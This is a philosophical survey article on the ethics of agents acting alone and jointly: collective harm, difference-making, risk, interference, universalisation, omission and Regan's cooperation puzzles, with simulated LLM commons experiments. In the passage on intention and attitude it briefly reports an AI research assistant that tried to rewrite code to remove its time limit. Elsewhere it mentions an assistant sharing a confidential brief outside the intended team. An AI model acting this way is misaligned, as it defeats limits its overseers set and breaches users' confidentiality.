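# The Ethics of Agents Acting Individually and Jointly

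## Agents, shared environments and kinds of moral judgement

The ethics of individual and joint action is the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes that depend on more than one agent. Its questions are whether each agent acted wrongly, whether they acted wrongly together, and who, if anyone, deserves blame. Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions under the headings of collective harm, joint action and collective responsibility. Logicians and computer scientists have come to them by modelling systems in which the decisions of several people or programs combine.

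An example with two factories on a lake illustrates much of the subject. Each factory can discharge its waste or hold it back. In a robust lake the fish die only if both factories discharge, while in a fragile lake they die if at least one does.

The robust lake:

| | B discharges | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A discharges | fish die | fish live |
| A holds back | fish live | fish live |

The fragile lake:

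| | B discharges | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A discharges | fish die | fish die |
| A holds back | fish die | fish live |

Suppose both factories discharge and the fish die. The conduct and the damage are the same in both lakes. But in the robust lake either factory could have saved the fish on its own by holding back, while in the fragile lake they could have saved the fish only by both holding back.

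Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, produce both patterns with a single river, in which 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish. The river behaves like the robust lake if each factory has 10 kg in store, and like the fragile one if each has 20 kg. They also consider a case with 20 kg at factory A and 10 kg at factory B, where only A can kill the fish alone. They take the example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), he has one company dump 100 kg and another 60 kg, and asks which of them caused the deaths if the lethal amount is 120, 80 or 50 kg. Both loads are needed at 120 kg, only the larger is enough by itself at 80 kg, and either is enough at 50 kg.

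An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on information and goals, such as a person, a company or a program. Agents share an environment when the outcome depends on what more than one of them does. An action profile specifies one action for every agent, so each of the four boxes in a table represents one profile. A coalition is any set of agents treated as able to choose their actions together, even if they have never met. A single agent also counts as a coalition.

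In the two lakes every profile leads to exactly one outcome. In real cases a profile can often lead to several, and Naumov and Tao (2018) allow for this in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*. They start from a shooting in California, where a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin with a gun that her grandfather had not locked away. Had the grandfather hidden the gun, the girl would have lived. With the gun left exposed, she could have lived or died. The police arrested the grandfather for possessing the gun, which he was forbidden to do as a convicted felon, and for child endangerment. The second charge concerns an omission, a failure to do something he could have done.

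Omissions appear in the tables like any other action. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Jiang and Naumov (2025) draw up the table for this arrangement in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. It has the same pattern as the table for the fragile lake, except that the prisoner dies because somebody fails to act. The table does not distinguish killing from letting die, so anyone who thinks killing is worse has to add that judgement separately.

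### Acting alone, in parallel and jointly

Knowing what a coalition could do does not settle whether its members are acting together. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, gives everyday cases that help illustrate the difference. In one, Hannah climbs a tree alone. She is the only agent acting, so if she breaks a branch, nobody else's conduct is relevant.

A crowd of commuters piles into a lift, and their combined weight jams it. Each is thinking only of getting to work, and some may even have tried to keep the others out. This is parallel action, in which several agents' actions combine in their effects without anyone coordinating them. In a variation, the people in the lift are a master criminal's accomplices, who pose as commuters and have agreed to jam it during a robbery. Their movements and weight are the same as the commuters', but they act jointly because they coordinate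 their actions towards something they do together.

Ordinary speech is a poor guide to the difference, since, as Butterfill points out, the genuine commuters also broke the lift "together". A common goal is not enough to make an action joint. Butterfill imagines two strangers who each decide to paint a large bridge red, start from opposite ends, and learn of each other's existence only when they meet in the middle. They did not paint the bridge jointly, as two friends who had planned the job would have. Theories of shared intention disagree considerably about what else is required.

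Environmental damage is a harder, borderline case. Many people pursuing their own projects may cause severe damage that none of them intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports that some philosophers are prepared to count this as something the polluters do jointly, but it leaves open whether they are truly acting together. Without coordination, the polluters seem much more like the commuters than the accomplices.

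The example of the two lakes leaves all this undecided. "Both discharge" is the same box whether the managers have never heard of each other or have agreed to discharge. If their agreement makes a moral difference, as most people would think, then an action profile and an outcome are not enough to base a moral judgement on.

### Making a difference and having the power to prevent

Even so, the tables are enough to distinguish two ideas that people easily confuse when they say that somebody "could have stopped it". An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without that act, assuming the other agents acted the same way. An agent has the power to prevent an outcome if some course of action available to that agent rules the outcome out, whatever the other agents do.

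In symbols, let *a* be the profile that actually occurred, let *a*₋ᵢ be what everyone except agent *i* did in it, and let *H* be the set of profiles that lead to the harm. Given that *a* is in *H*:

- agent *i*'s act made a difference if there is an action *b*ᵢ such that (*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) is not in *H*;
- agent *i* had the power to prevent the harm if there is an action *b*ᵢ such that, for every possible *b*₋ᵢ, (*b*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ) is not in *H*.

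The only change is that the action must work against everything the others might have done, not just what they did. So an agent who had the power to prevent a harm that occurred also made a difference to it, because what the others did is one of the things they might have done. The reverse does not hold. Suppose that only factory A discharges into the fragile lake. The fish would have lived if A had held back, so A's act made a difference. But A could not have guaranteed that they lived, since B was free to discharge as well.

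| Case in which the fish die | Did A's act make a difference? | Did A have the power to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust lake, both discharge | yes | yes |
| Fragile lake, both discharge | no | no |
| Fragile lake, only A discharges | yes | no |

This assumes that the factories choose at the same time, or at least without knowing each other's choice. If B chooses second and can see that A has held back, B can guarantee that the fish live by holding back too. Jiang and Naumov use this point to explain "give way" signs and similar traffic rules, which determine who decides with knowledge of the other's decision. For an agent who moves last and sees everything, the two tests coincide because the others have nothing left to do.

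In larger groups, difference-making and power also conflict with common sense. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes a hundred fishermen living by a lake whose fish die out if ten or more of the men overfish, and all hundred do. One man's overfishing would have made a difference only if exactly nine others had overfished, so no individual made a difference, and none could have prevented the outcome alone. Preventing it would have taken a coalition of at least 91, leaving at most nine to overfish.

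Jiang and Naumov treat power as the closer of the two ideas to responsibility. They start from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 before discussing its limits. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean having an action that guarantees prevention. This definition is exact and useful for many purposes, but it is hard to accept as an account of who deserves blame, because it implies that factory A is not responsible for poisoning the fish in the fragile lake even when it alone did so.

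The definition also counts some people as responsible who seem innocent. Jiang and Naumov describe a real accident in which Naumov's uncle, trying to obey the law, braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver had no way to prevent it, so by the definition the uncle is responsible and the driver is not. Jiang and Naumov remark that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known about the lorry's inertia. It would still be odd to blame him much for braking, so blame requires more than the power to prevent an outcome.

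### Bad outcomes, wrong acts and blame

People who argue over the dead fish may be making different judgements. One is that the outcome is bad. It would be bad even if a landslide had poisoned the lake, so this judgement doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) gives the example of someone saying that an earthquake ought not to have happened. The speaker is evaluating an event in which no one has broken an obligation.

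Calling an act wrong is a further step, and it can mean two things. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a draft he labelled "very rough", calls an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what he has reason to believe at the time. If I have every reason to think that my act will save your life, but it kills you, my act was subjectively right and objectively wrong. A careless or wishful belief is no excuse, because the subjective standard depends on what the agent has reason to believe.

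An act can be subjectively right without being the act most likely to be objectively right, as Parfit shows with the following case. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers must close one of three gates before they can find out which shaft the miners are in, and the evidence makes the two shafts equally likely.

| | Men in Shaft A | Men in Shaft B |
|---|---|---|
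| Close Gate 1 | ten saved | all die |
| Close Gate 2 | all die | ten saved |
| Close Gate 3 | nine saved | nine saved |

Closing Gate 1 or Gate 2 would save five men on average. Closing Gate 3 would save nine for certain, so the rescuers ought to close it, even though they know that doing so is objectively wrong. Wherever the men are, closing one of the other two gates would save all ten, and each of those gates has an even chance of being the objectively right choice.

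Parfit links blame to subjective wrongness. If Hitler's parents had known what would follow from having a child, having one would have been wrong, but they could not have known, and nobody blames them. Andrić argues for the same link using a case that turns out well, a later version of the miners example in which the rescuers use sandbags to block a shaft. If they gamble on one shaft and all ten men live, everyone will be glad about the result, but bystanders should still blame the rescuers for the risk they took.

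In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham argues against dividing wrongness into two kinds. He thinks a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, and that philosophers disagree about its answer. He offers a qualified defence of the view that the answer depends on all the facts except those about how things seem to the agent. In his example, Chen flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet. The switch sets off a bomb that kills twenty people, which Chen had no way of knowing would happen. Graham's objectivist replies that Chen acted wrongly but is blameless, like someone who takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. On this view, Chen would even have deserved blame for refusing to flip the switch.

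This reply works well for Chen, who does not know about the bomb. It works less well for the miners, because the rescuers know that closing Gate 3 is objectively wrong and a conscientious rescuer closes it anyway. Andrić adds that rescuers who later learn where the men were will still think they were right to play safe, whereas Oedipus, on learning whom he had killed and married, judged that he had acted wrongly. That seems a good reason to keep a subjective sense of "wrong", whatever one decides about the deeper dispute. According to *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Parfit later distinguished acts that are wrong relative to the facts, to the agent's beliefs and to the available evidence. His 1988 notion of subjective wrongness is closest to the last of these.

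When there are several agents, one agent may not know what the others will do. Suppose that, in the robust lake case, B credibly promises not to discharge its waste. A discharges to save the cost of carting its own waste away, B breaks the promise, and the fish die. A's act is objectively wrong if the fish matter more than the cartage, because A could have saved them. It is not subjectively wrong, since A had good reason to expect no harm, and A seems blameless. In the fragile lake case, B makes the same promise, but A discharges with every reason to think that its waste alone will kill the fish. B discharges too, so A's act makes no difference. It is still subjectively wrong, and B's conduct does not make A any less to blame for having been willing to do it.

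The final question is who must now repair the damage or stop it from happening again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) calls this forward-looking responsibility and separates it from blame for what has already happened. Philosophers dispute whether it should fall on those who caused the harm or on those best able to put it right, who may be different parties. A town with a water-treatment plant may be best placed to restore the lake without having helped to poison it, while a blameless factory A might still owe money towards new fish.

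### What counts as an autonomous agent

Philosophers usually expect an agent to do more than choose between discharging and holding back. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) uses a capacity for planning to explain both how people organise their own activities over time and how they act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics of collective responsibility hold that every action begins with an intention and that anything else is mere behaviour. Some of them also argue that groups cannot be blamed because they have no minds of their own. In this tradition, an autonomous agent is roughly one whose own intentions and plans direct what it does.

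Researchers on multi-agent systems, the field of computer science that studies programs interacting with one another and with people, require less of an agent. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, define an agent as a technical entity that acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or an organisation. One of their examples is a program that decides how loudly its owner's phone should ring. They call the principals autonomous, rather than the agents. They also note that an agent may follow an ethical directive incorrectly or an unethical one correctly, and in the second case the fault lies with whoever gave the directive. The logicians Jiang and Naumov require even less, since the agents in their formal definitions are just the numbers from 1 to *n*, each with a set of possible actions.

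Suppose that a program controls the valve at factory A. We can still ask whether opening the valve made a difference, and whether keeping it shut would have guaranteed that the fish lived. The answers do not depend on whether software can deserve blame. Someone who is sure that no program can be blameworthy can therefore accept everything said about the two lakes. They will look for blame among the people who built the controller, bought it or gave it its instructions, and may find that nobody deserves it. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

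## What makes a single agent's action a matter of ethical concern

When a manager opens a valve to release waste, people can object on several grounds. The waste may do damage, or it may endanger someone who ends up unhurt. It may disrupt other people's legitimate plans. The manager may be saving money only because a neighbour pays to cart waste away. The manager's reasons for opening the valve can also matter, and a manager who fails to close a leaking valve may be at fault for doing nothing. A single act can raise several of these concerns, but each also applies in some cases where the others do not.

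### Harm

The usual definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, applies the difference-making test to a person's welfare. An act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose an angler lives off the fish in the robust lake, where the fish die only if both factories discharge, and both do. If A had not discharged, the angler would still have a living, so A has harmed the angler. The same reasoning shows that B has too.

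The comparative account has trouble with cases in which a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and on the comparative account it did not harm him. Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. In a similar case, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to wipe out. The refugees would have died either way, yet the drone surely harmed them.

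Beckers and colleagues deal with this by using a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others. Let *H* stand for Batman having a heart attack, *C* for the cannonball hitting him, *S* for his dying of the heart attack, *K* for the cannonball killing him, and *D* for his death:

- *S* = *H*
- *K* = *C* and not *S*
- *D* = *S* or *K*

We test whether the heart attack caused the death by removing it while holding some of the other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, so we may hold *K* at "no". With *K* held there, Batman lives if he has no heart attack, so the heart attack was a cause of his death, even though the cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not.

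Harm needs two conditions. Let *u* measure how good an outcome is for the person, *o* be the actual outcome, and *d* be a default level of welfare, roughly what the person could normally expect. An act harms the person if:

- *u*(*o*) < *d*, so the outcome is worse than the default; and
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused *o* rather than an outcome *o*′ with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

An act strictly harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not really have turned out even worse.

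The distinction between harming and strictly harming someone matters in a case about a self-driving car. Bob's car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and he would need ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which hurts Bob less than the collision would have. Suppose the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. Then it harmed Bob, because if we hold fixed the fact that the collision never happened, he would have been unhurt had the car not hit the fence. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have hurt him more. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved out and back. If we add "alert Bob" to the car's options, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

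Beckers and colleagues usefully use their model to trace this quarrel to the question of which options the car had, but they do not try to settle it. The verdict depends on the options and default someone chooses, and they accept that reasonable people will choose differently.

### Risk

An act exposes someone to risk if, on the evidence available at the time, it might harm them. A man who fires a rifle through a hedge into a garden that happens to be empty acts wrongly, even though he harms nobody. Neither definition of harm covers his act, because both require a bad outcome. The rescuers who gambled on one shaft also acted wrongly, even though they happened to bring out all ten miners.

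Harm can also occur without unreasonable risk. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes medication, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original complaint. The doctor harmed the patient, but prescribing the medication was not subjectively wrong if it was sensible given the evidence.

Parfit measures the prospects of an act by its expected goodness, which multiplies each good or bad effect by its chance and sums the results. If an act has a 50% chance of saving twenty lives and a 20% chance of causing five deaths, its expected goodness is 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 lives. This measure is enough to distinguish the rifle case from the prescription case. But it doesn't account for who bears the risk, so the total might still be positive if a factory put one angler in serious danger to save many customers a little money.

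Consent seems to be part of what is missing. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, suggest that people who give informed consent to a risk have built the possibility of interference into their plans. The hard cases are the small risks everyone imposes on strangers, for instance by driving to work. Nobody could permissibly drive if imposing a risk without consent were always wrong, but there would be little reason to ask for the angler's consent if only the total counted.

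### Interference

Someone who locks a neighbour indoors for an afternoon has wronged her even if she would have had a miserable time outside. She is no worse off, but she could not do what she had decided to do.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) bases a principle on this kind of complaint. Hooker argues that to act is to follow an action plan, a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". His principle of autonomy forbids an agent from adopting an action plan that the agent is rationally constrained to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan. Murder clearly violates this principle because it is inconsistent with every plan the victim has.

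Kim and colleagues turn the principle into a test of whether two agents' plans are consistent. Let *a*'s plan be "if *C*₁, do *A*₁" and *b*'s plan be "if *C*₂, do *A*₂". The plans are consistent if *a* can rationally believe either that *A*₁ and *A*₂ can both happen, or that *C*₁ and *C*₂ cannot both hold. Suppose *b* steps into the road to catch a bus without noticing a car, and *a* drags *b* back. This is coercion, and the two actions clash. But *b* planned to cross if no car was coming, and *a* planned to pull *b* back if one was. Those conditions cannot both hold, so *a* has not interfered with anything *b* planned to do.

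Only ethical plans have this protection, so Hooker allows a bystander to grab a mugger's arm. He does not allow anyone to tie and gag a man who is about to falsify his tax return, because tying him up would also prevent many innocent things he planned to do.

The test for pairs of plans does not rule out throwing a bomb into a crowd. Because the thrower does not know who will be hit, he can rationally believe that any particular bystander will escape unhurt, but not that all of them will. Hooker therefore adds a principle of joint autonomy, which he and Tae Wan Kim also expressed in formal logic in 2018. An agent may not adopt a plan that it must believe is inconsistent with the ethical plans of several others taken together, provided those plans are consistent with one another. This condition is needed because if two bystanders both planned to take the last seat on a bus, one plan would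 fail whatever anyone else did.

The test is much weaker on risk. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who sees a pedestrian dash out while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but the driver can believe that it will not, so braking passes. Failing to brake will certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it fails. This seems right, but by the same reasoning someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger would also pass, since the stranger may well survive. Kim and colleagues would have to condemn the shooter under their separate requirement to maximise expected utility.

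Hooker argues for the principle from the premise that reasons must be the same for everyone. If I override your plans for certain reasons, I must accept that anybody with those reasons may override mine, and then I am deciding not to do what I have decided to do. The principle is more convincing than this argument for it, because the last step is doubtful. A ruthless businessman can accept that his rivals would be equally justified in trying to stop him, and still intend to win.

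### Unfairness and "What if everyone did that?"

Suppose A knows that B will cart its waste away from the robust lake. A discharges its own waste into the lake, the fish live, and A saves the cost of carting. The angler is no worse off and in no danger, and B can carry on as it planned. A's act seems wrong because it pays only if B refrains from doing the same.

People usually object to such conduct by asking "What if everyone did that?" The universalisation test based on this question rules out an act if everyone doing it would have unacceptable results. Hooker's generalisation principle instead requires the agent to be rational in believing that their reasons for acting are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Factory A's reasons for discharging are that it saves money and that the fish will live. If Factory B discharges for the same reasons, the fish die,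 so A's second reason no longer holds.

Kim and colleagues write the condition as follows, with *C*(*a*) for the agent's reasons and *A*(*a*) for the act:

◇ₐ P( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

The symbol ◇ₐ means that agent *a* can rationally believe what follows, P means that what follows is physically possible, and ⇒ₓ means that *x* takes the reasons to justify the act. So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s own reasons still held. A man who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone in his position stole, shops would tighten their security and he would not get away with it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time also fails if other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

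The principle also seems to condemn some innocent people. A swimmer goes to the beach at dawn because she likes it empty. If everyone who likes an empty beach went at dawn, it would be full, so her reasons may fail the test, but she has treated nobody unfairly. The people asleep at home are giving up nothing for her sake, whereas B pays for cartage. Unfairness of this kind seems to require that others give something up by refraining, and the formula doesn't include that condition.

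Parfit raises a different objection to the universalisation test, which is that ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous. He makes this point when discussing Donald Regan's cases, where doing one's part in the best joint plan can make things worse if the other person does not do theirs. Suppose two factories, A and B, can flush out a poisoned lake only if both open their sluices, and opening just one would flood the village. It would be best if both opened them, but if A knows that B will not, A should keep its own shut.

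The objection does less damage to the generalisation principle, because an agent's reasons can include what others will do. "Open the sluice if B is opening too" is a plan that everyone could follow. But this also gives wrongdoers an excuse. In the case of the hundred fishermen, the fish die out if ten or more of them overfish. If the others hold back, a man who overfishes because the stock will survive anyway fails the principle's test. But if the other 99 are all overfishing, he can say that the fish are doomed and he may as well have some. The fish would still be doomed if everyone with that reason overfished, so he passes the test.

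### Simulated commons

Researchers have tried universalisation on software agents that share a resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation for agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Five agents, all using the same model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, the program removes the fish and announces who took what, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten tons each, because the remaining 50 double to 100. The stock collapses if it drops below five tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a common pasture and factory owners on a shared river.

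Each model had 15 runs, five in each setting. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of them, Claude-3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The other eight models in the main results never did, and most of them collapsed the resource in about a month. Piatti and colleagues also let four GPT-4o agents interact for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit regardless of the others. The survival rate fell to 33.3% and catches became much less equal, though in some runs the older agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

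Piatti and colleagues also report that a prompt based on universalisation made the resource last significantly longer. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) describe the prompt as stating that if everyone takes more than a given sustainable amount, the shared resource will decrease next month. They repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup and found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it.

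This does not show that moral reasoning succeeded, because the prompt contains arithmetic that weaker models may be unable to do for themselves, and Piatti and colleagues trace most failures to an inability to work out long-term effects. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the prompt out of its version of GovSim for a similar reason, since the prompt gives the agent reasoning that a method of coordination is supposed to produce. An entirely selfish agent that cared about its catch over the whole year would also have reason to avoid overfishing, so the lake's survival does not prove that the agents were fair.

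These models are now old, but later work suggests that better reasoning is not enough. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models could fail even when coordinating required no sacrifice. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents running a fishery could make laws to penalise large catches, transfer resources or expel a member. They wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Extended reasoning and a stocked treasury at the start each helped only in part. The agents had apparently found a solution, so a failure of foresight does not fully explain the collapse.

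The universalisation test, which asks "What if everyone did that?", suits GovSim because every agent there has the same role. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead gives one agent, the king, the right to take everything left in the pool. The test suits the king's action poorly because no other agent is in a position to do the same.

### Intention and attitude

Two people lie to an official, saying they do not know where a certain woman is. One lies for convenience, while the other is hiding the woman because she is a refugee. Their words are the same, but the lies differ under Hooker's principle. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and the first speaker's lie would not achieve its purpose. If everyone lied to protect refugees, officials would stop believing those lies too, but they still would not learn where the refugees were.

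The test works only if we can say what an agent's reasons are. The watch thief could try to escape it by claiming that he steals only watches, and only on Tuesdays. Kim and colleagues answer that the plan must contain the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act, and the day of the week plays no part in justifying the theft. This is a fair reply to an honest agent, but an observer may find the requirement hard to apply.

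The difficulty is greater with software. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite code to remove a strict time limit. An engineer might type the same line to correct a faulty limit. Hooker would attribute reasons to a machine if we could routinely explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives, as with a household robot that says it leaves the dishes because water makes its joints rust. Someone who doubts that software has aims can still object to the effect of the change, which was to defeat the purpose of the limit.

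Attitudes can also matter when the conduct is faultless. Suppose two managers both hold back their waste, one out of concern for the angler and the other because an inspector is watching. Virtue ethics, which starts from character, is well suited to describing the difference between them. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, describes it as concerned with what an agent is rather than what it does. Most people would think better of the first manager. But the angler has no complaint against either, so it seems best to treat this as a judgement about the managers and not as a reason for concern about their acts.

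### Omission

A neighbour promises to water your plants but doesn't, and they die. A causal model can easily represent this omission, because "does not water" is one value of a variable. The problem is how to avoid counting every failure to help as harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, so on the comparative account Batman has harmed him.

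Beckers and colleagues avoid this with the default. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so not getting them does not leave him below his default. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season, not getting them would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm from the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. If the default is a customary tip of 20%, a waiter who gets nothing suffers a harm of 0.2, even if the customer had considered tipping 50%.

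The default does not help determine who failed to act. Suppose your plants would normally have lived. The neighbour who promised could have saved them, but so could a stranger across the road who also had a key. If the model includes both people, it implies that both harmed you by doing nothing. To excuse the stranger, we have to leave him out of the model or appeal to the promise, which is not part of either condition.

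*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what an agent did with a default action instead of a default level of welfare. This works well for the plants example, because watering is the default for someone who has promised to do it and doing nothing is the default for a stranger. It works badly for the doctor example, as Beckers and colleagues point out. Prescribing the drug was presumably the default action, so the account implies that the prescription did no harm, although it made the patient seriously ill. An account of omissions seems to need both a default level of welfare, based on what the victim could expect, and a default action, based on what could be expected of each agent.

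### Concerns missing from the list

A recent survey can be used to check these grounds for gaps. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched the index PhilPapers for philosophical work since 2023 on the ethics of AI agents. They kept 33 of the 46 papers they found and sorted the concerns into eight themes, with 85 narrower headings. The survey cannot show that a list for agents in general is complete, because it used only one index and included only English-language papers about AI.

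Several of the themes, such as accountability, delegation and the nature of AI agency, concern who answers for an act or whether it counts as an act. Others, such as privacy, fit the grounds already described. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, a lawyer asks an AI assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it outside the in-house team. This is interference even if no outsider misuses the brief, because the plan to keep it confidential has failed. Deception is usually interference too, because people who act on a lie are not carrying out the plan they think they are.

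Free-riding is only one kind of unfairness. An agent that systematically disadvantages a marginalised group may be unfair even if it doesn't benefit from anybody's restraint. Discrimination of this kind means treating some people worse than others without good reason, and we can detect it only by comparing many of the agent's decisions.

The survey also covers "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing that a decision has a moral side. A programmer may approve code from an AI agent without noticing that someone has to decide how long the program keeps personal data. Even if no single approval is wrong, the habit may damage the programmer's judgement. Any list of grounds for objecting to single acts will miss this harm.

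### What we can judge without knowing about the other agents

If we know exactly what factory A did and why, but nothing about B, we can say whether A meant to ruin the angler but not whether it actually ruined the angler. In the robust lake, A's waste harmed the angler only if B discharged as well.

In the fragile lake, A's waste was enough to kill the fish by itself, but whether A harmed the angler still depends on what B did. If B discharged nothing, A harmed the angler. If both loads arrived together, the fish would have died even without A's load, and, unlike in the cannonball case, there is no other fact to hold fixed. Only the two discharges together pass the causal test, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the factories harmed the angler jointly but not individually. If A's load killed the fish before B's arrived, A alone harmed the angler, for the same reason that the heart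 attack harmed Batman.

Risk depends on what B was likely to do. Let *p* be the chance that B discharges, and suppose that A's choice does not affect it. By discharging, A raises the chance that the fish die by the following amounts:

| | If A holds back | If A discharges | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust lake | 0 | *p* | *p* |
| Fragile lake | *p* | 1 | 1 − *p* |

A careless neighbour therefore makes A's discharge more dangerous in the robust lake and less so in the fragile one.

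The remaining grounds refer to other agents by definition. An act interferes only if it upsets somebody's plans, and the joint version of interference requires a set of plans that could have succeeded together. An agent free-rides only if others hold back to their own disadvantage. To judge an omission, we have to know what people could expect of the agent and who else could have stepped in. Only intention can be judged by looking at A alone, though A's intentions may include a view about what B will do.

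## When each agent acts rightly and all together act wrongly

In the part of morality that depends on consequences, people can each act rightly and still act wrongly together. So even if we know what every agent did and why, judging their acts one at a time can miss a wrong they did together.

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) describes two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button they can push. Neither can influence the other. Each outcome has a number that measures how good the resulting state of the world is, so the two have no conflict of interest.

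| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

According to act consequentialism, which Regan calls act-utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done in the circumstances. Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. If Whiff had pushed, the outcome would have been worth 0 instead of 6, so he was right not to. The same is true of Poof. Yet the outcome would have been worth 10 if both had pushed.

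This is possible because the two judgements hold different things fixed. When we ask what Whiff should do, Poof's failure to push is part of the circumstances, like the weather. When we ask what the two of them should do, it is one of their options. Let *a* be the profile that occurred and *v* the value of a profile:

- agent *i* acted rightly if *v*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) for every action *b*ᵢ open to *i*;
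- the agents together acted rightly if *v*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*b*) for every profile *b*.

Any outcome Whiff can reach alone is also open to the pair, since Poof can keep doing what he is doing. So if the pair has done its best, each member has too. But each member can do his best without the pair doing its best, because the pair can also change both acts at once. As Regan puts it, everyone's acting rightly is necessary but not sufficient for the best outcome.

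An obvious reply is that Whiff and Poof should both push. J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism in roughly this way, arguing that rational people of goodwill who know each other to be so will choose the best combination. Regan agrees that the right choice is obvious in some sense, but it does not follow from act consequentialism, because both men also satisfy that theory if neither pushes.

An appeal to symmetry doesn't help either. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so perhaps the theory must require the same act of both, and it is better if both push than if neither does. Regan answers with another table, in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If they must act alike, both should push. But if both push, each could have raised the value from 3 to 4 by not pushing, so both have acted wrongly.

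The robust lake, where the fish die only if both factories discharge their waste, has this pattern if we count the cost of carting the waste away. Suppose the fish are worth 10 and carting away each factory's load costs 1. The outcome is then worth 8 if both factories cart their waste away, 9 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

Even an agreement to push may not help. If both men break it, each can say that things would have been worse if he alone had kept it. An act consequentialist has to accept this excuse, though someone who thinks promises bind us regardless of their consequences will not.

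### Slopes, flat valleys and peaks

Parfit pictures the table of possible outcomes as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher. An agent acting alone can move only along a row or column, while two agents acting together can also move diagonally. He classifies cases by what would have happened if one agent alone had acted differently.

| If one agent alone had acted differently | Position | Did each act rightly? | Did they together? |
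|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome would have been better | on a slope | no | no |
| It would have been the same | in a flat valley | yes | no |
| It would have been worse, and a better one was open to them together | on a lower peak | yes | no |
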